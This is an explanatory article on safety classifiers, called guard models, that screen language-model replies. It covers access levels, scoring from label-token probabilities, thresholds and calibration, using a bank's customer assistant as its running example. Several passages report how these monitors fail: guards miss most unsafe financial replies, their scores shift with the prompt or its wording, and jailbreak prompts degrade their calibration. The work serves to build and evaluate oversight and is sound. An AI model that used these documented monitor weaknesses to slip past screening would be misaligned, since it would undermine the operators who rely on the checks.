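# White-box safety classification of language model outputs and the access it requires

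## Which model is classified, which model classifies, and what can be seen of each

A safety classifier for a language model decides whether text the model has written is harmful. Some classifiers use only the text. Others also use the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, and the internal vectors, called activations, from which it computed those probabilities. Anyone who receives a reply can read the text, but the probabilities and activations are available only to someone with access to the model. A company that rents its model from a provider often has little of that access.

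The Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco is in roughly this position. Its customer assistant, ia.i, uses OpenAI's programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026), the first phase reached about 300,000 customers, and the bank wants to reach all of them by the end of 2026. Itaú tested generative AI for almost two years before letting customers use it because the technology hallucinates, which its technology chief, Ricardo Guerra, said in BOL's *Itaú lançará Inteligência Itaú, IA generativa para atendimento aos clientes* (2024) a bank cannot accept when dealing with clients. Guerra explained in Exame's *Com nova plataforma proprietária de IA, CTO do Itaú estima escala inédita* (2026) that the actual system has a gateway that chooses, case by case, among commercial models and engines the bank developed with a start-up.

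In a simpler example, a bank's assistant runs on a single closed model, which the bank can use only through the provider's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them. A customer asks the assistant, "Should I move my savings into this fund?" The model writes a reply, and the bank has to decide whether to show it to the customer.

### From prompt to reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It first splits the customer's question into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual block as containing an attention layer, which weighs the different parts of the text so far, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms the vector at each position, with normalisation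 steps in between. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations.

From the last of them the model computes its logits, one raw number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the reply so far is "You" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary holds only "should", "could" and "cannot", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The model then selects one token, either by taking the most probable (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It adds that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one.

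The softmax loses only the logits' common offset and preserves the ratios between the candidates' probabilities. Logits of 12, 11 and 10, for example, would give the same three probabilities. Choosing a token loses far more information. Once the model has chosen "should", the text doesn't show whether that word had a probability of 66.5% or 99%, or that "cannot" had a 9% chance. The bank could estimate the probabilities roughly by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this requires many calls.

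In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is lost between the activations and the logits. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Then they trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to recover facts about the picture that the question did not cover, such as the number of other objects. For Llama-3.2-11B, a probe on the activations of the best layer missed the count by 0.73 objects on average, against a baseline error of 2.00. The error was 1.18 when the probe used the largest logits, twice as many as the model has layers. It rose to 1.60 with only the 20 largest, about as many as several commercial APIs return, and to 1.78 with just the two logits for "yes" and "no".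 The experiment tested for objects in pictures rather than harmful advice, and a probe can find information that the model itself doesn't use. Still, the results suggest that less information is available at each step towards the text, and that the sharpest loss comes when most of the logits are unavailable.

### Two models and two tasks

The model that writes to the customer is called the guarded model, because the bank wants to check its outputs. The bank may do this with a second language model, called the guard model, which a developer has trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. *ProGuard* (2025) calls the guarded model the target model, F, and the guard model G. G judges the query put to F and, optionally, F's response.

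That "optionally" covers two tasks. Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced a guard model with downloadable weights, calls them prompt classification (is the user's request harmful?) and response classification (is the reply harmful?). The bank's decision is response classification. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls this response moderation and describes it as deciding whether the response is unsafe *given the prompt*, so the guard model has to read the customer's question but classify only the reply.

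Guard models do not always judge a reply independently of its prompt. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) describes a test in which every reply was a single blank space, which is harmless. Llama Guard's probability for "safe" averaged 62.1% when the prompts came from a safe set and 29.0% when they came from an unsafe one. Since the replies were identical, the prompts must account for the gap. A bank using such a guard might block an appropriate refusal because of what the customer had asked.

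The guard model is itself a language model, so the account of generation above also applies to it. It splits the question and the reply into tokens, computes its own activations and logits, and gives its verdict as the next token, "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of "unsafe", computed from the logits for the label words, is the label-token score. A single reply to a customer therefore produces separate sets of activations and logits in the two models. A probability of 66.5% in the guarded model concerns which word comes next in a sentence about savings, whereas 66.5% for "unsafe" in the guard model concerns a verdict on that sentence after the guarded model has written it.

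### Thresholds and errors

To turn a score into a decision, the bank has to choose a threshold, the score above which it withholds the reply. Any threshold will lead to two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Lowering the threshold generally reduces the misses and adds false alarms.

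Two sets of real counts show how much the rates can differ. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) provides the first, which covers three open-weight guarded models. Its method classifies prompts using only the probabilities of the five most likely first tokens of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the second. The team, at Bloomberg, collected 7,340 replies from financial question-answering systems while testers tried to provoke bad ones, then ran several guard models over the replies. They report precision (the share of flagged items that were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items flagged). The counts for Llama Guard 3 are calculated from its precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.12, and are approximate because both figures are rounded.

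| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five token probabilities, on prompts | 2,339 | 160 | 113 | 4,387 | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, on financial replies | about 93 | about 679 | about 105 | about 6,463 | 88% | 1.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the two methods, because they differ in task, data and what counts as harmful. The second row is the more worrying one for a bank, because the guard missed nearly nine in ten unsafe replies even though its false positive rate looks excellent. Gehrmann and colleagues say that the guard models had been trained on general lists of harms such as violence and hate speech, and that few of those lists cover a question like "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a stock-market fund). A lower threshold would help only if the guard already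 gave harmful replies somewhat higher scores than harmless ones.

Making a guard more sensitive can also make it flag more harmless text. The same researchers rewrote the guards' instructions to cover financial risks and also tested the guards on 649 ordinary, harmless business queries. With the new instructions, ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, caught 25% of unsafe replies instead of 2%, but it also flagged 32.8% of the ordinary queries, up from none.

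Even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections when harm is rare. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a service where 0.01% of queries are malicious. At the rates in the table's first row, a classifier screening a million queries to that service would catch about 94 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 25,100 harmless ones. The same classifier had much higher precision on the test set because more than a third of the prompts there were harmful.

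### Black, grey and white boxes

The bank's access determines which of these numbers it can use, but the terms for levels of access are inconsistent. Xie and colleagues distinguish black-box methods, which use only the prompt and the reply; grey-box methods, which use a limited part of the model's internal information, for example only the output probabilities; and white-box methods, which can use weights, attention values and the rest of the internal state. If grey-box means only the probabilities or the logits behind them, this division suits the bank well because its boundaries match steps of the generation process. Each level also includes the one below it. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, anyone who holds the weights can compute the log-probabilities, and log-probabilities provide more information than black-box access does.

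Other papers define these levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts activations as grey-box, along with sampling probabilities. It reserves "white-box" for full access, including weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, and uses "de facto white-box" for access that lets outsiders run any process on a system but not copy its parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) follows it in counting activations as grey-box.

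Researchers who estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer tend not to use the grey-box category. Both *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) call methods that need token probabilities white-box. The software package in *UQLM* (2025) offers "white-box" scorers that work through any hosted API that returns token probabilities. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) instead treats probabilities as part of black-box access, so a method is grey-box only if it needs raw logits. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as access to logs, system prompts and records of tool calls. Its standard example is an enterprise that deploys a third party's model, as the bank does.

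A method that reads five token probabilities from a hosted service may be called black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on who is describing it. A bank that finds "grey-box access" in a contract would do better to ask for the quantities by name, such as logprobs, logits, activations or weights. For logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities that APIs return, it would also need to ask how many tokens are included at each position.

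### Four combinations, and a hard case

Each of the two models can be open-weight or closed, which gives four arrangements. The table assumes that the bank runs the open-weight models on its own machines. If the bank rents one from a host that returns only text, it has only black-box access to that model, whatever the licence permits.

| Guarded model | Guard model | What the bank can read in the guarded model | What the bank can read in the guard model |
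|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | Open-weight | Activations, logits, text | Activations, logits, verdict |
| Open-weight | Closed | Activations, logits, text | Verdict, perhaps a score |
| Closed | Open-weight | Text, perhaps some logprobs | Activations, logits, verdict |
| Closed | Closed | Text, perhaps some logprobs | Verdict, perhaps a score |

With a closed guard model, the bank lacks a few extra numbers and may also be unable to tell whether an image reached the guard. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports tests with images on two guard models that accept only text. The experimenters ran these guards themselves and knew that their own software dropped the image before the call, so they could be certain that the guards had never received it. They decline to say the same of a third-party guard that the deployer cannot inspect, because from outside, an image that never arrived looks the same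 as one that the guard received and let pass.

A closed guarded model with an open-weight guard is the natural choice for the bank, and vendors offer guards for this arrangement. IBM's *IA confiável* advertises the company's open Granite Guardian models as able to detect risks in the prompts and responses of any AI model. This is also the arrangement in which the terms are easiest to misuse. For example, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of the open guard model Qwen3Guard that labels each token of another model's reply safe, unsafe or controversial as soon as it is produced. This early warning is useful, since Xie and colleagues found that most unsafe outputs were detectable early, for instance within the first quarter of the text. The bank can download this guard, read its activations and retrain it, but it can't do the same with the closed model, so it is unclear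 whether to call this white-box classification.

The classification is white-box with respect to the guard model but black-box with respect to the guarded model, however quickly the tokens arrive, because the guard receives only text. Suppose two closed models write the same reply to the same customer, but one gave "should" a probability of 66.5% and the other 99%. The guard receives identical tokens from both, computes identical activations and returns the same score. More access to the guard would not reveal the difference. The bank would need the guarded model's own probabilities, and the provider decides whether to share them.

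## Turning a guard model's label probabilities into a safety score

Two of the logits that a guard model computes for its verdict belong to the words "safe" and "unsafe". If the bank reads only the written word, it learns which of the two logits was higher. To learn by how much, it can apply the softmax to those two logits alone and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

*p*(unsafe) = exp(*z*(unsafe)) / (exp(*z*(unsafe)) + exp(*z*(safe)))

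Here *z*(unsafe) and *z*(safe) are the logits of the two words. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* uses the same calculation for nine open guard models, changing only the words, because some guards output "harmful" or "unharmful" and others "yes" or "no".

Suppose the bank's assistant replied, "Yes, this fund is a good place for your savings", and the guard computes logits of 2.0 for "safe" and 0.5 for "unsafe". Their exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so the score is 1.65 / (1.65 + 7.39), or 0.18. The guard outputs "safe", as it would with a score of 0.01.

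Adding the same number to both logits doesn't change the softmax, so the score depends only on the difference between them, which here is 1.5. The bank can therefore compute the score even when a hosted service returns logprobs and withholds the logits. A logprob is the token's logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position, so that number cancels when the bank takes the difference. If the number is 2.25, the bank receives −0.25 for "safe" and −1.75 for "unsafe", and the score is still 0.18.

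With top-k logprobs, one of the labels may be missing from the list. The bank can still bound the score, because a missing token can't be more probable than the least probable token listed, or have more than the probability left over by the listed tokens. Suppose the service returns five tokens that together have 97% of the probability, with "safe" at 90% and the fifth token at 0.4%. "Unsafe" then has at most 0.4%, so the score is at most 0.4 / 90.4, about 0.004. The bound is much looser if "safe" has only 3% and the fifth token 2%, because the score could then be anything up to 0.40. If "safe" is the missing label, the same reasoning gives a minimum score, and if both labels are missing, the score could be anything.

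### What the bank can do with a score

Relying on the written verdict amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. With the score, the bank could set the threshold at 0.15 and withhold the reply about savings, even though the guard's verdict was "safe". *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes Google's guard model, criticises some earlier guards, such as WildGuard, for giving only a binary output, because their users can't choose thresholds. But anyone who runs WildGuard can compute a score from the logprobs of its decision words, as Hu (2026) later did in *Safety-Flag*, so the criticism applies fully only when a provider returns nothing except the verdict.

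Scores also affect how fairly researchers can compare guards. *ShieldGemma* compares them by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. It reports F1 at the best threshold for models that give scores, and the F1 of the verdict for models that give only a verdict. On Google's own set of replies, the mid-sized ShieldGemma reached 0.753 and WildGuard 0.656. Some of that gap may come from using the best threshold for ShieldGemma but not for WildGuard.

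Label probabilities can also rank cases by confidence, so that the guard leaves the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Hu tested this with six general-purpose language models that had to flag or pass about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, so scores of 0.02 and 0.98 are equally confident. When the less confident half of the items went to a reviewer, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half, while OLMo-2-7B's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%. For all six models, ranking by this probability identified errors better than ranking by the model's own 1-to-10 confidence rating or by the agreement among five sampled answers.

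Scores from several classifiers can also be averaged. If one guard gives the reply 0.18 and another gives it 0.70, the mean is 0.44, whereas a vote using only their labels, "safe" and "unsafe", would be a tie.

### Llama Guard's and ShieldGemma's definitions

Llama Guard receives a list of harm categories and the conversation, with an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. Each of these words is a single token in its vocabulary, so, as *Llama Guard* explains, the user can read the score from the probability of the first token. The score covers all the categories together because the guard lists the codes for the violated categories after "unsafe", past the position where the score is read. To get a score for one category, the bank would include only that category in the guard's instructions, so six separate scores would take six calls.

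ShieldGemma's instructions state one policy at a time, such as a ban on hate speech, and ask whether the reply violates it. The answer has to start with "Yes" or "No". Its paper defines the score as

(exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2α)

where LL is the logprob of the word. With *T* = 1 and α = 0, the settings behind the published comparisons, this is the label-token score. A higher *T*, the temperature, shrinks the difference between the logprobs and moves the score towards 0.5. At *T* = 2, for instance, the 0.18 in the example becomes 0.32. Raising α also moves the score towards 0.5, and does so most when neither word is likely.

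The sample code in Google's *shieldgemma-2b*, the model card for the smallest version, applies the softmax to the "Yes" and "No" logits without either adjustment. It prints a score of 0.731, which corresponds to a "Yes" logit one unit above the "No" logit. ShieldGemma 2, which checks images, also outputs the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*.

*ShieldGemma* uses the highest score for any policy as the overall score. If a reply scores 0.05 for hate speech, 0.10 for harassment and 0.18 for dangerous content, its overall score is 0.18. This may be too low even if all three scores are accurate, because the chance that the reply violates at least one policy could be as high as their sum, 0.33. Harms that no policy covers don't affect the score. In Hu's tests, ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, including most of those from a benchmark with a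 broad range of harms, which Hu attributes to ShieldGemma's policies covering only four types.

### Grading on a scale of numbers

A guard can also give its verdict as a grade. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a language model to grade how malicious a user's request is, then reads the model's logits for the number tokens instead of the number it writes. The method applies a softmax to those logits and averages the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 9, if the model gives 60% probability to "7", 30% to "8" and 10% to "2", the grade is 6.8, whereas the written answer would be "7".

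SelfGrader uses two grades, one for how malicious the request is and one for how benign. It subtracts the benign grade from the top of the scale and averages the result with the malicious grade. If the benign grade in the example is 3.0, the final score is 6.4, the average of 6.8 and 6.0. SelfGrader blocks the request because this score is above the scale's midpoint of 4.5. The actual system uses a scale from 0 to 100, keeps only the 20 most probable numbers for each grade, and gives the model graded example requests to show it how to use the scale.

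The researchers tested SelfGrader on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against six kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training. On average, SelfGrader let through 2.51% of the jailbreak prompts and Llama Guard let through 70.05%. The paper describes Llama Guard as classifying prompts by its written label, so the comparison doesn't show how Llama Guard would have done with a lower threshold on its score. Grading took 0.77 seconds per request, nearly as long as the 0.86 seconds the model needed to answer one.

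Removing parts of the method shows where the gain comes from:

| Version of SelfGrader | Jailbreak prompts let through | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.51% | 1.91% |
| Without graded examples | 70.27% | 0.70% |
| Malicious grade only | 1.16% | 29.26% |
| Benign grade only | 48.47% | 0.17% |

The graded examples contribute most to the improvement, more than the finer scale does. With them, even a two-number scale let through only 11.07%. Zhang and colleagues also bound the distance between the score and an ideal grade. The bound includes the grading model's own error, so it is weak for a model that grades badly.

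SelfGrader classifies prompts, and these results don't show how well it would grade replies. By default, it uses the guarded model as the guard too, which requires access to that model's logits. The bank's guarded model is closed, so the bank would more likely use a separate open-weight model for grading, which the method allows.

### How much the wording of the question matters

The label-token score depends on the instructions as well as on the text under review. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured this effect in seven models that accept both images and text. They asked each model to classify inputs as "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, and read the score from the first token. They worded the question in 15 ways, keeping the task and the labels the same. One benchmark had 2,037 test images, and the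 other had 4,031 inputs that combined an image with a query.

Depending on the model and benchmark, an input's score had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across the 15 wordings, which is large for a score between 0 and 1. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, one ordinary wording could give 0.25 and another 0.75, on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold. Paraphrases that asked for the same output format accounted for 87% of the variation.

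The models were most often wrong on the inputs whose scores varied most. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the second benchmark, the error rate was 14.6% in the most stable tenth of inputs and 52.9% in the least stable tenth. The least stable tenth had the higher error rate in all 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

Weng and colleagues averaged the scores from all 15 wordings. They judged scores mainly by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows steeply when a classifier gives a high probability to the wrong label. The average had a lower penalty than the best single wording in 13 of the 14 combinations, even though the researchers used the correct labels to pick that wording. Averaging just three wordings was typically enough to get 60% of the full average's improvement over an ordinary single wording.

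The averaged scores were still poor probabilities. Their mean penalty was 0.624 on the first benchmark and 0.743 on the second, compared with 0.693 for a classifier that always outputs 0.5. They ranked inputs better, placing a random unsafe input above a random safe one about 73% of the time.

Thresholds also transferred badly. The researchers used training data from the first benchmark to choose a threshold at which the averaged score would flag 5% of safe inputs. It flagged 6.0% of them in that benchmark's test data and 17.4% in the second benchmark. After recalibration with labelled examples, which the next section covers, the averaged score still flagged 17.4% on the second benchmark. A bank that wants a particular false positive rate therefore has to check it on its own customers' conversations.

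All seven were general-purpose models that classified inputs, and a guard model trained on one fixed set of instructions may be steadier as long as the bank keeps to those instructions. The problem remains with text alone. Hu reworded the policy for four general-purpose language models on three text benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 cases, the model kept its leaning towards false alarms or misses, but Weng and colleagues point out that the false positive rates moved by as much as 48 percentage points. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed the leaning in four cases.

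### When neither label is likely

Renormalising discards the total probability of the two labels. Logprobs of −0.25 for "safe" and −1.75 for "unsafe" give "unsafe" a renormalised probability of 0.18, and so do −5.25 and −6.75, because the difference is 1.5 in both cases. But the two labels together have 95% of the probability in the first case and only 0.6% in the second. In the second case, the guard would almost certainly output something else, perhaps an apology, or "Safe" with a capital letter, which is a different token.

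A model that has not been trained as a guard can fail to give a valid answer. When Meta's researchers gave the classification task to Llama2-7b, the model from which they built Llama Guard, it produced only malformed answers, and they recorded its performance as zero. The two label logits would still have yielded a score for every item, and a reader could not have detected the problem from the scores alone.

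Weng and colleagues checked whether this effect could explain the instability in their experiment, and it probably doesn't. Inputs whose probability of "U" before renormalising varied more had more errors in all 14 combinations, while inputs whose combined label probability varied more had more errors in only seven. This comparison covers only changes in the combined probability from one wording to another, so it doesn't show how far the bank should trust a score when that probability is always low.

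One remedy, used in Hu's method, is to supply a fixed opening for the model's answer and read the logprobs at the next position, where one of the two options has to follow. Another is ShieldGemma's α. With α = 0.1, the original example scores 0.24, but the one in which the labels have 0.6% of the probability scores 0.49, close to the 0.5 that favors neither label. The bank could also record the labels' combined probability and send a reply to a person whenever that probability is low. Both α and this check need logprobs, because the two labels' raw logits don't reveal their combined probability without the logits for the rest of the vocabulary.

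### Guards that reason before they answer

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma give their verdict first, so the score reflects any doubt that remains after reading the reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard, writes out its reasoning before the verdict. By the time it reaches the label, its own reasoning is part of the text from which it computes the logits. The label probability is therefore conditional on that reasoning, and the guard might have reasoned differently on another run. If *r* stands for one possible piece of reasoning, the probability that the bank wants is an average over all of them:

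*p*(unsafe | reply) = Σᵣ *p*(*r* | reply) × *p*(unsafe | reply, *r*)

Suppose that in seven runs out of ten the guard concludes that the reply about savings is general information and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.01. In the other three it concludes that the reply is personal investment advice and gives 0.99. The average is about 0.30, which correctly shows that the case is doubtful. A single run would give the bank either 0.01 or 0.99, with no sign of that doubt.

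*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from the reasoning guard it tested were at zero or one, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that wrote only a label had well-spread scores. The paper also introduces a fast guard, ResponseGuard, so the researchers had an interest in showing the weaknesses of slower ones, but the share of scores at the extremes is a simple count.

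Hu's results are more favourable. They include R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, with the score read after the reasoning. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the improvement must come from better decisions, since the reasoning model was right 81.5% of the time and the ordinary one 53.6%. But some of the reasoning model's scores must also have fallen between zero and one, because otherwise its error would have been 0.185, its share of wrong answers.

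The scores also helped somewhat in finding the mistakes. Hu measured the error rate among the most confident items, averaged over every possible size of that group. It was 0.121 for the reasoning model, compared with about 0.185 for a random ordering. Qwen2.5-7B, which does not reason first, had a lower average of 0.096 despite making slightly more mistakes overall. This suggests that a score read after reasoning can still be informative, but may be less useful for identifying doubtful verdicts than the score of a comparable model that answers directly. Hu ran the reasoning model only once, and it is a general-purpose model rather than a guard.

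Reading the score before the guard finishes reasoning might recover some of the lost uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a study of general question answering, also found that the logprobs of final answers could be heavily saturated after long reasoning. On two of its datasets, the researchers interrupted the reasoning 95% of the way through and asked for the current answer, when the model had often not settled on one. The bank could try this with an open-weight guard, though the study did not test safety verdicts.

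The bank could also run the guard several times and average the scores, though the guard would have to generate its reasoning again each time. If nearly every score is close to zero or one, the average is almost the same as the share of runs that end in "unsafe", which the bank can calculate without logprobs. This would be useful with a closed reasoning model such as OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, whose API hides the logprobs, so Hu could obtain only a verdict and a stated confidence. However, ten runs allow only eleven possible scores, and adding more runs could keep the customer waiting longer for a reply.

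## Whether a score of 0.9 means nine times in ten

The bank can read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance that a reply is harmful only if the guard is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated guard gives verdicts with 90% confidence, nine in ten of them are correct. The softmax doesn't guarantee calibration. It makes the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" add up to one for any pair of logits, including badly mistaken ones.

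Confidence is again the probability of the chosen verdict, so the reply about savings, which scored 0.18, was judged "safe" with a confidence of 0.82.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a guard's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

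ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

Here *B*ₘ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of predictions. Suppose a guard makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, of which 80 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.60, of which 60 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 and the second has none. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.075, or 7.5%.

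A reliability diagram shows the same information before averaging. It plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence, so a calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the point at 0.60 is on the diagonal and the point at 0.95 is 0.15 below it, so the guard is overconfident there.

A guard with a low ECE can still give misleading confidence scores, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out. Suppose the guard flags 100 replies as unsafe with a confidence of 0.9 and is right about 80, then passes another 100 with the same confidence and is right about all of them. Overall, 180 of the 200 verdicts are correct, or 90%, so the ECE is zero. Yet an "unsafe" verdict with a score of 0.9 was right only eight times in ten. On a benchmark where half the replies are harmful, a guard that always outputs 0.5 also has an ECE of zero, even though its scores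 are useless for telling harmful replies from harmless ones.

The Brier score would expose that guard. It is the average squared difference between the score *p* and the truth *y*, which is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A guard that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and a perfect guard scores 0. The guard in the ECE example scores 0.211. If it had output a confidence of 0.80 instead of 0.95 for the first hundred predictions, its ECE would have been zero, but its Brier score would still have been 0.200. Most of its Brier score comes from its failure to separate harmful replies from harmless ones, which better calibration can't fix.

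Calibration is also separate from ranking, the ability to give harmful replies higher scores than harmless ones. If the bank squared every score, 0.9 would become 0.81 and the calibration would change, but the replies would stay in the same order. *Safety Reconstructed* measures ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on that order. Of the 13 guards it compares, the largest Qwen3Guard had the highest area, 94.1 out of 100, and an average ECE of 13.8%. Llama Guard 3 had a much lower area, 87.3, but was better calibrated, with an ECE of 9.5%.

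### Nine guards on twelve datasets

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, from October 2024, appears to be the first systematic study of guard calibration. It covers nine open guard models and 12 public datasets. The researchers consider an ECE above 10% poor. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for replies, from MD-Judge, which classifies only replies. The highest was 28.5% for prompts, from the original Llama Guard, and 28.0% for replies, from a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark to judge whether attacks succeed.

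The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. The HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 15.1% on HarmBench's own replies and 52.5% on replies from another benchmark, WildGuardMix. WildGuard's ECE for prompts ranged from 4.4% to 33.8%. Two of its three lowest figures came from datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where a guard can get a low ECE by confidently flagging everything. Without those two datasets, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1%, and the permissive version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard has the lowest average, at 15.5%. So the study doesn't clearly establish which guard is best calibrated for prompts.

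The most common fault was overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on WildGuardMix prompts with a confidence above 90%. The researchers did not find this in MD-Judge or either Aegis model.

Jailbreaks made calibration much worse for prompts. On a set of jailbreak prompts and the replies to them, the six guards that can classify prompts had ECEs of 34.9% to 69.3% on the prompts, while all nine had ECEs of 12.1% to 30.8% on the replies. WildGuard classified the prompts best, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was still 34.9%. Its confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular verdict was right, though ECE uses the absolute size of each gap and so doesn't show whether WildGuard was too confident or too hesitant. Prompt length doesn't explain the problem, since all three versions of Llama Guard had their lowest ECE on the longest prompts.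 The researchers suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the replies do.

Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the replies, which matters more to the bank because it classifies replies. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala. Llama Guard's was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Some of this variation is noise, because there were only 33 to 69 replies from each model. On 33 replies, even a perfectly calibrated guard with a confidence of 0.9 in every verdict would show an ECE of about 4% by chance. The differences between these models are several times larger than that. A bank that measures its guard's calibration should therefore measure it again when the provider replaces the guarded model.

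The researchers also tested the guards on replies from three closed models. On GPT-4's replies, all nine guards had an ECE of 0.0%. The attacks had failed and GPT-4 had clearly refused, so the verdicts were easy. The bank can learn little from this result about how the guards would score the rare harmful reply.

### Scores that depend on the prompt

Guards are likely poorly calibrated on replies in part because their scores partly depend on the prompt. In the earlier test with blank replies, the newer versions of Llama Guard depended on the prompt more than the original did. The gap between safe and unsafe prompts grew from 33 points to 41.5 for Llama Guard 2 and 46.5 for Llama Guard 3.

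*Safety Reconstructed* found the same effect with real replies as with blank ones. Its researchers paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged an additional 42.4% of the replies and WildGuard an additional 30.8%. ShieldGemma flagged no more, and NVIDIA's NemoGuard an additional 0.4%. The last two use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies, which is probably why they avoid the problem. If an unsafe prompt raises a reply's score, a score of 0.9 for a refusal may mostly reflect the customer's request.

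### Later measurements

Later studies have tried to improve guards' calibration through training. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) observed that guards give different scores to replies that mean the same thing. In their example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. They generated paraphrases of replies and trained six guards to give all versions of a reply a similar score. The training doesn't require labelled examples, but it requires access to the guard's weights.

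They then measured calibration on BeaverTails, a benchmark of replies that people have labelled. The training reduced the ECE of the larger Llama Guard 3 from 25.6% to 18.3%, and that of the smaller one from 28.3% to 18.5%. It also lowered the ECE of both ShieldGemma models, though they remained above 42%. It raised the ECE of both of IBM's Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated, with the smaller one going from 4.7% to 8.9%. They claim improvements of up to 40%, but the largest in their tables is about 35%, and the average ECE of the six guards fell only from 27.3% to 24.2%.

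*Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, introduces LLaDA-Guard, which computes its score differently. The guard hides some of the words in a reply and measures how well a language model can restore them, once assuming the reply is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. This is meant to reduce the influence of a single alarming phrase, because the guard has to account for the whole reply.

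LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 guards, 8.75%, and the lowest Brier score, 0.085. Its average ECE was less than one percentage point below Llama Guard 3's, and it ranged from 1.9% to 16.0% across the seven datasets. The comparison comes from LLaDA-Guard's developers. They also read an ordinary "safe" or "unsafe" verdict from the same trained model, but they report only ranking and F1 for that version, so their results don't show whether the new score improves calibration.

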